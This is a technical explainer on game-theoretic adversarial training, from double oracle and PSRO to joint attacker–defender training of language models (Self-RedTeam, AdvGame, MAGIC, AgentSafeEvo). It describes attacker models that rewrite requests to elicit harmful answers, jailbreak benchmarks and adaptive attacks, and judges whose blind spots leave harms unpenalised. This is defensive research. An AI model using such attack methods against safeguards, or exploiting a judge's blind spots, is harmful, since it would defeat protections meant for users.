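With exact best responses, the algorithm always finds an equilibrium of a finite game. Every pass except the last adds at least one new strategy, so it must stop eventually. When it stops, no strategy in the full game would improve either side's result, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium.

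In the robot problem, a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route against any mixture of sensors, so the robot's best responses are exact. McMahan and colleagues ran double oracle on seven versions of the problem, and it needed between 14 and 47 passes, although the number of possible routes was enormous. In the version with the most sensor placements (328), double oracle took 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took 104.2 seconds.

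The number of passes depends partly on how many strategies the equilibrium mixes. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that in symmetric games with random payoffs, the equilibrium mixes about half of all strategies on average. The algorithm would have little advantage in such games, but in the 15 games the paper tested, the equilibria mixed far fewer strategies than the games contained.

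Nobody can search every possible attack on a language model. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), replace the exact search with reinforcement learning. In each training episode, the learner faces one opponent drawn from the other side's mixture. At the end of the round, the learner joins the pool, and trial games are used to estimate the new entries in the table.

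Approximate best responses weaken the guarantee. Dinh and colleagues proved that if every response comes within ε of the best possible result, double oracle converges to a pair of mixtures from which neither side could gain more than ε by switching. Suppose that in pass 3 of the example, the red team's training misses A3 and the blue team's misses D4. Neither side finds an improvement, so the loop stops with a value of 0.37, although the true worst case is 0.77. The red team's response was 0.4 short of the best one, so the theorem holds with ε = 0.4, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

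According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with equilibrium weights still converges in a finite game if each search has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. A single failed search is therefore a poor reason to stop. The team should repeat the last search from several starting points and treat the final mixture only as unbeaten with the resources available.

When the table contains errors, a solver also favours defences that looked good partly by luck, so the team should measure the chosen mixture again with fresh attempts.

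### Do agents trained this way generalise better?

Lanctot and colleagues tested whether PSRO reduces overfitting to a training partner. They first used the simplest form of multi-agent learning, in which two agents learn at the same time and each treats the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. In a laser-tag game, these pairs earned much less reward than agents from the same run. They then repeated the test with a parallel version of PSRO that trains ten levels of agents at once.

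| Map | Reward lost with a partner from another run, simple training | Reward lost, parallel PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

The simple method's agents had adapted to one another and not just to the game. The effect was absent in two other games where the agents hardly needed to react to each other, so it depends on how closely the players interact. This test adds both players' rewards together, because being tagged cost no points. In a zero-sum contest that sum is constant, so a hardening team should instead compare attack success rates between attackers and defenders from different runs.

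These results are for the whole mixture of agents. With only the highest-level agent, the losses were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that the mixture is important during play as well as in training. This holds on the first two maps, but on the largest map the single agent did slightly better than the mixture.

### Latest, uniform, equilibrium or regularised weights

Lanctot and colleagues designed PSRO so that a team can use any rule for turning the table into training weights, and several older methods are special cases. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives the simple loop that cycles. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

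The example below shows how the choice affects the next defence. In both passes, the red team has found A1 and A2. The table contains only D1 in pass 2 and both D1 and D2 in pass 3.

| Weighting rule | Weights on A1 and A2, pass 2 | Blue team's response | Weights on A1 and A2, pass 3 | Blue team's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0 and 1 | D2 | 0 and 1 | D2 |
| Uniform | 1/2 and 1/2 | D4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | D4 |
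| Equilibrium | 0 and 1 | D2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | D4 |
| Equilibrium, at least 20% each | 0.2 and 0.8 | D2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | D4 |

In pass 2, the equilibrium rule selects the same opponent as the simple loop. With only D1 in the table, A1 looks useless to the attacker, so the blue team trains against A2 alone and gets another specialist. With uniform weights, the blue team reaches D4 one pass earlier. Bighashdel and colleagues call this problem overfitting to the equilibrium of the restricted game, which may be a poor guide while the table is small.

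One remedy is to regularise the equilibrium by keeping some weight on every strategy. The last row gives each of n strategies a weight of at least γ/n, with γ = 0.4, the setting that worked best for lowering exploitability in Lanctot and colleagues' poker experiments. This minimum is too small in pass 2, where D4 becomes the best response only if A1 gets at least 37.5% of the weight. A minimum still guards against forgetting, as uniform draws from the pool do.

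Other researchers have mixed the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or with earlier training targets. Bighashdel and colleagues also describe running a gradual equilibrium solver on the table and stopping it early, once neither side could gain more than a set amount. The team can adjust that amount to control how closely training follows the equilibrium.

Uniform weights also have a weakness if the pool drops duplicates. Starting from A1 and D1 with both sides moving at once, the attack pool grows to A1 and A2 and the defence pool to D1 and D4. They stop there because A2 is the best attack against an even mixture of D1 and D4, and D4 is the best defence against an even mixture of A1 and A2. The even mixture of D1 and D4 has a worst case of 0.575. Fictitious play avoids this problem by counting repeated choices, which lets D4's share grow. Solving the table would also help, because it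 would put all the weight on D4.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, a neural-network version of fictitious play, in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, but fictitious play eventually reached a lower level. The researchers suggest this is because fictitious play learned an average strategy for each decision, whereas PSRO picks one whole strategy at the start of each game. PSRO won more than fictitious play did against fixed opponents.

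Equilibrium weights are easiest to justify in zero-sum games, including those with an added penalty for false alarms. In other games, the payoff table can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and finding even one can be computationally hard. Some variants of PSRO instead use correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players. Red and blue teams have little reason to coordinate, so keeping the payoff close to zero-sum is probably better.

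### When progress comes one step at a time

Double oracle can be extremely slow even when the equilibrium is simple. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name n − 1.

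Double oracle doesn't jump to that number, because beating the opponent by one scores higher than beating it by a hundred. The highest number in the table can rise by at most one per pass, so with 1,024 numbers and a random start, the algorithm needs at least about 340 passes on average. With about a million numbers, it needs at least about 350,000. The players can name their numbers one binary digit at a time, using 10 digits in the first game and 20 in the second, so the second game takes only about twice as long to describe. The number of passes therefore grows exponentially with the length of the game's description.

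Every best response and every equilibrium in this proof is unique, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help. Zhang and Sandholm also construct examples with simpler structures, but these require the algorithm to break every tie in the least helpful way. In one of them, the algorithm is slow because it adds strategies that bring no improvement. Requiring a minimum gain from each added strategy would prevent this, but it would not speed up the number game.

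These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle has reached strong play in very large games within tens or hundreds of passes. But a hardening team may be able to run only ten passes, and a contest can resemble the number game if the best attack is always a slightly more extreme version of the last. If the success rates show this escalation, the team can add some far more extreme attacks and defences by hand. In the number game, adding the highest number to both sides would end the process at once.

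### A defence that gets worse between rounds

Even when double oracle is heading towards an equilibrium, stopping early can be risky. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a small game in which the mixture becomes more exploitable before it improves. Translated into attack success rates, with new attacks B1 to B3 and new defences E1 to E3, it looks like this:

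| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The algorithm starts with B1 and E1, and the defender's worst case is 0.7, against B2. It then adds B2 and E2. In the resulting two-by-two table, E2 is better than E1 against both attacks, so the defender plays E2 alone. But the red team has not yet found B3, which beats E2 90% of the time, so a team that stopped after this second pass would have a worse defence than the one it started with. The next pass adds B3 and E3 and brings the worst case down to 0.5.

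McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle avoids this by solving two games in each pass. In the defender's game, the defender may mix only the defences in its pool, while the attacker may use any attack. In the attacker's game, the attacker may mix only the attacks in its pool, while the defender may use any defence. With E1 and E2 in the pool, the defender's best mixture is two thirds E1 and one third E2, which has a worst case of 0.63. The worst case cannot rise from one pass to the next, because the defender can still use every earlier mixture after its pool grows.

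Solving a game with an unrestricted attacker is hard, so the trainable version, anytime PSRO, trains one attacker continuously while shifting the defender's mixture towards the defences that do best against it. If the attacker were always an exact best response and each mixture came within ε of the least exploitable one, the defender's worst-case loss would never rise by more than 2ε between passes. In practice the attacker is only an approximate best response, and in a small version of Battleship, anytime PSRO's exploitability varied more than ordinary PSRO's.

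A second extension, self-play PSRO, also adds a mixed strategy to the pool in each pass. It trains an extra learner against the opponent's current best response and saves the learner's average behaviour over the pass. In rock-paper-scissors with 50 moves, a method that adds one pure strategy at a time has to collect all 50 before it can play the equilibrium, whereas a single mixed strategy can come close to it immediately. Self-play PSRO did best in most of McAleer and colleagues' experiments, especially in the first few passes. But its exploitability tended to level off higher than anytime PSRO's, and the extra learner needs more computation. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to anytime PSRO later in training, but have no principled rule for when to switch.

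Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection to training against an equilibrium mixture just to prevent the worst case from rising. With any method that keeps a growing pool, the least exploitable mixture over that pool can't become more exploitable as the pool grows. A team could therefore train with whichever weights find useful strategies fastest, and calculate the least exploitable mixture only when it needs a defence to deploy. Judging each pool by its least exploitable mixture also allows fair comparisons between weighting rules. If a team instead judged uniform training by its uniform mixture and double oracle by its equilibrium mixture, it would be comparing how the pools are used as well as how they are built.

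### Rewarding new strategies for being different

A PSRO loop can also change what counts as a good response. The usual approach adds a diversity term to the learner's objective. For the attacker, it looks like this:

new attack = the attack y that maximizes u(y, x) + τ × diversity(pool with y added)

Here x is the defender's training mixture and τ is the weight on diversity. Suppose one candidate attack succeeds 77% of the time and adds 0.1 to the pool's diversity, while another succeeds 70% of the time and adds 0.6. With τ = 0.2, the second scores higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.79. Its success rate is seven percentage points lower, so with the diversity term, even an exact search finds only an approximate best response. Reducing τ towards zero over the rounds removes this gap in success rate.

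Bighashdel and colleagues distinguish two main types of diversity. Behavioural diversity compares what strategies do, and response diversity compares their results against the opponents in a cross-play table. Response diversity is easy to calculate from the table, but different attacks can have matching rows. An attack can also seem novel because it fails in an unusual pattern.

This second problem is part of a broader criticism by Yao and others. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, they found that spreading out the payoffs in the table doesn't necessarily bring the pool closer to an equilibrium. Yao and co-authors instead try to enlarge the set of strategies that the pool can produce by mixing. Adding strategies to this set can't raise its minimum exploitability. For a red team, this is a reason to measure what an attack does rather than rely only on its row of success rates.

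Rectified Nash, a diversity method that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, would be a bad choice for a blue team. It trains each new strategy only against the equilibrium opponents that the learner already beats or ties, to build on the strategy's strengths and produce a wide range of specialists. A defender trained this way would practise against the attacks it already stops and neglect the ones that get through.

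### The cost of filling the table

PSRO uses most of its compute to train the best responses and measure the new pairings. In games, measuring the pairings can take more compute than training. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that the trial games used to fill the table take up most of the method's compute, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) also describes them as computationally demanding. At 200 attempts per pairing, round 10 needs 3,800 new attempts and round 50 needs 19,800. In a short hardening loop, training a new attacker is likely to take more compute than running these attempts.

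A team can skip some measurements because it needs the table only to set the training weights. Uniform weights do not require the table, and anytime methods can learn their weights from the contest with the continuously trained attacker. But a team that never fills in the table loses its main evidence of cycling and forgetting, so it should still test some old pairings.

The other saving comes from not training each response from scratch. The parallel method of Lanctot and colleagues starts all levels at once, and each level trains against the current versions of those below it. This saves time but uses slightly outdated opponents, which may be why the method's exploitability levelled off in two-player poker. A later method, NeuPL, stores all strategies in one neural network so that a new strategy can use what the others have learned. The drawback for a red team is that attackers sharing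 a network are likely to share blind spots.

### A red-teaming game for language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of this approach to language models. An attacker tried to draw harmful text from a defender over several turns of conversation. Both were versions of a three-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards. A third model scored each exchange for toxicity, and these scores served as the payoffs in a zero-sum game.

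Each side kept a pool of models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new model against the other side's mixture, then filled in a table of toxicity scores and solved it for new equilibrium mixtures. They added a diversity term that compares what the models write, because attackers trained against a fixed defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. In one example, 54.7% of such an attacker's attacks were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing.

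Ma and colleagues report that exploitability fell as the pools grew. But the toxicity model supplied both the training reward and the payoffs used to calculate exploitability, so the result would not reflect any harmful text that the model failed to detect. They also prove convergence to an approximate equilibrium, provided the weight on diversity shrinks to zero.

The researchers also conclude that the game has the spinning-top shape, with the most cycling among strategies of middling strength. They base this on how the spread of payoffs changed during training, which is indirect evidence because payoffs can vary widely even among strategies that can be clearly ranked from weakest to strongest. Counting cycles in the cross-play table would have been a better test.

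### A game about controlling a computer system

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to a simple model of cyber defence in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource over 100 time steps. A player earns 1 point for each step it holds the resource, loses 2 points for trying to take it, and loses 1 point for checking who holds it. Neither player automatically sees the other's moves.

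The researchers trained a defender against five attackers that follow fixed rules, such as moving at regular intervals or in bursts. They call the method Flip-PSRO, but in their main experiments they kept the pool of attackers fixed and did not solve for an equilibrium. They compared weighting the attackers equally with weighting rules that favour the hardest ones. Two of these rules measure difficulty by how often the defender fails to hold the resource for a target share of the time, and another by how far the defender falls short of a specialist trained against that attacker alone. They also trained one defender against the five attackers in sequence for comparison.

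| Training | Average reward against the five attackers | Lowest reward against any of them |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker after another | 23.4 | 9.2 |
| Uniform weights | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| More weight where the shortfall from a specialist is larger | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| More weight where control falls below 50% of the time | 31.1 | 16.4 |
| More weight where control falls below 70% of the time | 27.4 | 9.3 |
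| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | 23.7 |

The averages here come from the five separate results. The paper's printed averages for the first row (23.2) and the third (28.9) don't match those results.

Cadet and colleagues emphasise the average, on which the 50% rule did best. The shortfall rule is the better choice when the worst case matters more, because it came close to the specialists' lowest result, though its average was lower. The sequential defender shows signs of forgetting. It scored 23.5 points against the last attacker in the sequence, almost matching the specialist's 23.7, but only 9.2 against the second attacker, where the specialist scored 42.0.

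The defenders also faced seven attackers they had not met in training. The sequential defender averaged 14 points and had a negative reward against three of them, while the best Flip-PSRO defender averaged about 32. The new attackers used the same kinds of rules as the training attackers, with different timings, so the result is good evidence that the benefit of training against a mixture carries over to variants of known attacks. The test didn't include a new family of attacks or an attacker trained against the finished defender.

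## Training both sides at the same time

In most of the schemes so far, a learner trains in rounds, each lasting until it has a good response to a fixed set of opponents. Both sides can instead learn at the same time, each taking a small step against the current opponent. Neither side then has time to specialize fully against the latest opponent. The image classifier of Balcan and colleagues likewise did better under attack with fewer steps per round.

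Small steps don't remove cycling, however. The two sides drift gradually through the same cycle instead of jumping from one specialist to the next, and the cycle can widen.

### Why plain gradient updates spiral

In the smallest example, each side controls one number. The defender picks x, the attacker picks y, and the attacker's payoff is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of the payoff is y in the defender's direction and x in the attacker's. With a step of 0.1, the defender moves downhill and the attacker uphill:

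x′ = x − 0.1y

y′ = y + 0.1x

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

x′² + y′² = x² − 0.2xy + 0.01y² + y² + 0.2xy + 0.01x² = 1.01(x² + y²)

The terms in xy cancel, and the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. After 100 steps the pair is 1.6 times as far from the equilibrium as it was at the start. A smaller step size η slows the spiral but doesn't stop it, because the factor is 1 + η².

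Taking turns helps a little. If the attacker responds to the defender's new position x′ instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, so the pair goes round a closed loop forever. The average of its positions approaches zero, as the averages do in fictitious play, but a team that deploys the latest defender gets whatever point on the loop training stopped at.

### Pulling the strategies inwards

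Now let each side also pay a penalty for its distance from zero, which adds a pull of strength 0.2 to each update:

x′ = x − 0.1(y + 0.2x) = 0.98x − 0.1y

y′ = y + 0.1(x − 0.2y) = 0.98y + 0.1x

The terms in xy cancel again, leaving

x′² + y′² = (0.98² + 0.1²)(x² + y²) = 0.9704(x² + y²)

After 100 steps, the squared distance has fallen to 5% of its starting value. The current strategies converge, so the team can deploy the latest defender without keeping an average. With a step size of 0.1, the pull must exceed about 0.05 to overcome the spiral.

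This worked so well because the pull was towards the equilibrium, which a team doesn't normally know. If the pull is towards x = y = 1 instead, the updates converge to the solution of a different game, at about x = −0.15 and y = 0.23, where y + 0.2(x − 1) = 0 and x − 0.2(y − 1) = 0.

Regularised Nash dynamics, which DeepMind used to train a program for the board game Stratego, corrects this in stages. It solves the game with the pull included, makes the solution the new reference point, and repeats. In the xy game, each stage cuts the distance from the true equilibrium to about a fifth of what it was.

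The same idea works on the example table, with a penalty for moving away from a reference mixture. Suppose each side starts with an even mixture as its reference and pays 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The defender's solution makes each defence's probability proportional to

its reference probability × e^(−its attack success rate / 0.1)

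By symmetry, the attacker keeps playing A1, A2 and A3 equally. The defender puts 80% of its weight on D4, and the worst case is 0.30 instead of 0.25. When that mixture becomes the new reference, D4's weight rises to 98% and the worst case falls to 0.255.

Magnetic mirror descent, a closely related method, keeps each update near the current strategy and also pulls it towards a reference strategy called the magnet. With a fixed magnet and a small enough step, the current strategy converges to the solution of the penalised game, so the team has to weaken the pull or move the magnet to get closer to the equilibrium of the original game.

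*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) builds on a third method, Nash-MD, in which a strategy repeatedly responds to a blend of its latest version and a reference model. Nash-MD's convergence proof also covers the current strategy, but only in a tabular setting, where each probability can change independently. Changing a language model's answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others, so the proof doesn't carry over.

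### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system that trains a single language model to play both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request. It then answers the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.

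A judge model labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for giving a harmless answer, and for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. These rewards are zero-sum, so the attacker can also gain points by provoking an unnecessary refusal. Separate rewards, outside the zero-sum game, encourage both roles to follow the required format and the attacker to preserve the request's original intent. Each update uses experience from both roles, and Liu and colleagues found it important to normalise the two roles' rewards separately.

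A comparison run trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. A classifier that sorted attacks into 35 tactics put 86.3% of this run's attacks in one tactic. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 in the attacker-only run. This fits Tava's finding that an attacker narrowed its range of attacks sooner against a fixed defender, though hardly further.

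The comparison with defender-only training used Qwen2.5-14B. Both versions in the table also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general quality.

| Attack success rate | Original model | Defender-only | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

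Self-RedTeam did better than the defender-only version on three of these four sets of disguised harmful requests. But the defender-only version seems to have trained only on plain requests, since the paper describes rewriting only for runs with an active attacker. The gain may therefore come from training on disguised requests rather than from an attacker that adapts. A frozen attacker that rewrites requests would have been a better control.

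The defender was also much weaker in longer conversations. An automated attacker that plans over several turns still succeeded on 66% of harmful goals against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76% before training. The test had only 50 goals, so the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Separate models and a non-zero-sum reward

Paulus and colleagues argue against using one model for both roles. They say that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender, and that the two aims may interfere with each other in training. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models together.

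They also reject the zero-sum reward. Their defender should either answer a harmless request helpfully or deflect a harmful one by offering safe, related information. If the attacker simply earned whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. AdvGame therefore swaps the two goals:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
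|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to deflect |

Gibberish now earns neither side any reward. The attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and a rewritten request that changes the original meaning always ranks below one that keeps it.

This is a good objection to zero-sum rewards that grade the quality of answers, but not to all zero-sum rewards. When the payoff is the attack success rate, gibberish counts as a failed attack. In Self-RedTeam, if the judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets the full reward on a harmless request. If the attacker's only aim is harm, a zero-sum payoff with a fixed limit on false alarms is simpler and keeps the minimax guarantees. A reward like AdvGame's is useful when the attacker also searches for false alarms, but it lacks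 those guarantees, so the defender's equilibrium strategy may not be the one that performs best in the worst case.

AdvGame's judge picks the better of two outputs, because language models compare outputs more reliably than they assign absolute scores. The training conversations are generated by models whose parameters are running averages of those being trained, which smooths out sudden changes. This averaging is a practical substitute for the blend in Nash-MD, but not for the averages of fictitious play.

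| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success rate | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, fixed attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, fixed attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP, adaptive | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG, adaptive | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

PAIR and TAP write readable attacks, like those AdvGame trains on. GCG produces unreadable text, and AdvGame has no advantage against it. AdvGame's model complied with 94.4% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, down from 100%. Compliance fell much further on Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a weaker attacker that produced too few difficult harmless requests.

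Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the non-zero-sum reward is not the main reason for these results. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam trains with GRPO and uses scores instead of comparisons. It still differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its reward and its use of separate models. Attacks against this version succeeded 22.3% of the time on WildJailbreak, about halfway between the rates for Self-RedTeam and the full AdvGame, and 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. Removing the running average from the full system raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. The ablations don't include a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so the argument about gibberish remains untested.

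### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Training against a frozen attacker that still rewrites requests is a control that shows whether the attacker's continued learning helps. Two systems, AdvGame and MAGIC, have this control with comparable measurements, both on Qwen2.5-7B. MAGIC, the earlier training loop whose attacker declined late in training, uses a mostly zero-sum reward and two separate models that take turns updating.

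| Attack success rate on WildJailbreak | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC | 12.7% | 19.8% |

The two systems used different judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In AdvGame, continued learning halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench (5.1% and 4.7%). In MAGIC, the rate was lower with the frozen attacker.

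Wen and colleagues emphasise that their full system balances safety and usefulness better. Its defender complied with 96.8% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, versus 91.6% for the version with a frozen attacker. Under the loss introduced earlier (attack success rate + k × false-alarm rate), the full system is better only if k is above about 1.4. A fixed limit on false alarms would have made the two versions easier to compare.

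The frozen attackers also differed in strength. AdvGame's attacker had learned only to write in the required format, while MAGIC's had already trained on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Continued learning may add less when the attacker is strong from the start.

AdvGRPO, a system by Bullwinkel and colleagues, suggests that the attacker needs a strong start. When both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. AdvGRPO first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between training the two models, switching every ten steps. It normalises each part of the reward separately so that no part outweighs the others. In single runs, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the defender was 31.7% after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2% after training with a 14-billion-parameter one.

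AdvGRPO's ablations, each with three random seeds, don't include a frozen attacker, but they do vary how often the sides alternate:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, alternating every 10 steps | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Alternating every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

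The differences between the first two rows are all within the variation between seeds. The attacker's starting strength seems to matter more than whether the sides switch every step or every ten steps, but three seeds are too few to settle either question.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench, since both defenders end at 4.7%. But they took AdvGame's figures from the AdvGame paper, and the two papers report different rates for the same original model, 31.6% in one and 18.8% in the other. The equal final rates are therefore weak evidence that the defences are equally good.

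*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends joint training to agents that use tools. The attacker builds a whole task, including the user's request, the tools and what the tools return. The defender attempts the task several times, and each attempt earns +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for doing the legitimate part of the work. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. One baseline freezes the attacker after its initial training and updates only the defender, which is the right control for the question here.

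AgentSafeEvo also addresses a weakness of zero-sum rewards in training. The attacker earns most from a task on which every attempt fails, but GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so such a task teaches the defender nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each task by how much the defender's rewards vary across attempts:

wᵢ = 1 + λ × (σᵢ − average σ) / (largest difference from the average σ)

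Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, and λ sets the strength of the weighting. With λ = 0.5, three tasks with standard deviations of 0, 0.5 and 1 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weight applies to both sides' updates, so the attacker also learns less from tasks where the defender always loses. The drawback, as with the even-match rule for choosing opponents, is that the most dangerous attacks get less weight in training.

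### What the equilibrium theorems prove

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both include a safety theorem. Liu and colleagues consider a zero-sum game in which an unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and a safe answer earns zero or more. They assume the defender can always refuse, which is safe but unhelpful and earns zero. According to their theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium.

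The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker who always sends that prompt limits the defender's payoff to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could switch to refusing everything and earn at least zero, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their answers partly at random. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt P, to which the best answer is a refusal worth zero. The defender would answer another prompt, Q, with an unsafe answer half the time and an excellent one worth +1 the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to Q, because the average reward there is also zero. The defender loses nothing by answering Q this way, because the attacker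 never sends it. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender's answers to Q would be unsafe half the time.

MAGIC's theorem closes this gap with a stricter type of equilibrium. The attacker moves first and the defender responds, so Wen and colleagues use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's answer must be the best one after every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They define an answer as safe if its reward r is zero or more, and assume that each prompt a has a safe fallback answer f. Any answer d that the defender gives with positive probability must then earn the maximum, so

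r(a, d) ≥ r(a, f) ≥ 0

This rules out the defender in the example, whose unsafe answers to Q earn −1.

The inequality does not depend on the attacker's strategy, so a defender that answered every prompt as well as possible would be safe whether or not it had trained against a learning attacker. Liu and colleagues write that fixing either side nullifies their guarantee, but MAGIC's theorem shows that safety requires only the defender's half of the equilibrium. In practice, a defender cannot train on every prompt, so it needs the attacker to find the prompts where training would help most. An attacker that has narrowed to a few methods does this badly, and the theorem does not guarantee safety on the prompts it misses.

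The rewards used in training also fit the theorems less well than they seem to. Both systems add a score for harmlessness to a score for correctly choosing whether to refuse. If the two scores are equally large, a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless earns −1 + 1 = 0, which counts as safe if only negative rewards are treated as unsafe. A perfect defender would still prefer a safe and helpful answer, which would earn 2, but a reward of zero or more no longer guarantees safety.

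AdvGame has an equilibrium argument of its own, which shows that its game has a unique equilibrium if the models can choose their answers to each prompt independently. But AdvGame's game includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and this changes the solution. At that equilibrium, the odds of an unsafe answer are

the original model's odds × e^(−reward gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty and the gap is how much more a safe answer earns. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, a model that originally answered unsafely half the time would still do so about 0.7% of the time. The equilibrium defender also depends on whether the original request was harmful, which the trained defender can only guess from the rewritten version.

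### From an equilibrium to a trained model

None of these runs shows that training reached an equilibrium, and some results show that it didn't. MAGIC's defender still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the attacks from WildJailbreak, as scored by the same judge model that supplied its training reward. At the equilibrium in the theorem, that rate would be zero. Automated attacks aimed directly at the finished defender succeeded even more often, and the strongest worked 54.7% of the time.

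Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but they take Self-RedTeam's nearly perfect record of harmless answers during training as a sign that it was heading towards the safe region. That record covers only the diagonal of a cross-play table, where each defender faces the attacker from the same point in training, and the diagonal can look just as steady even when training is cycling. Estimating the duality gap would be a better test.

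Even a proven equilibrium would be safe only by the judge's standards. If the judge misses a type of harm, the defender is not penalized for causing it and the attacker is not rewarded for finding it, so neither side has a reason to expose the mistake. In AdvGame, reward and safety diverged when Paulus and colleagues replaced comparisons with absolute scores. Both sides' rewards on validation data looked better, but the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. The rewards were not comparable because they came from different judging methods, and a team that watched only the training curves would have chosen the worse defender.

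Liu and colleagues retrained Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter model with a newer judge, and it improved on 8 of 11 safety measures, although the original judge still scored several of the tests. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on one judge's quirks, but two judges can miss the same failures. The final evaluation should therefore use a judge that played no part in training, and people should check a sample of the answers it passes as well as those it flags.

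## Choosing a scheme, stopping and reporting

Few studies test several training schemes on the same problem. Three that do reach different conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

### Comparisons between schemes

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines while an attacker falsified its sensor readings. The controller's score is the power it gains or loses compared with leaving the turbines unsteered. In one scheme, each controller trained only against the latest attacker. In another, it trained against a uniform pool of all earlier attackers. In the third, both sides learned at the same time.

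The researchers tested the best controller from each scheme against the strongest attackers. The winner came from the latest-only scheme and still gained 7.9% in its worst case. A controller trained on random sensor noise, with no attacker, lost 39%.

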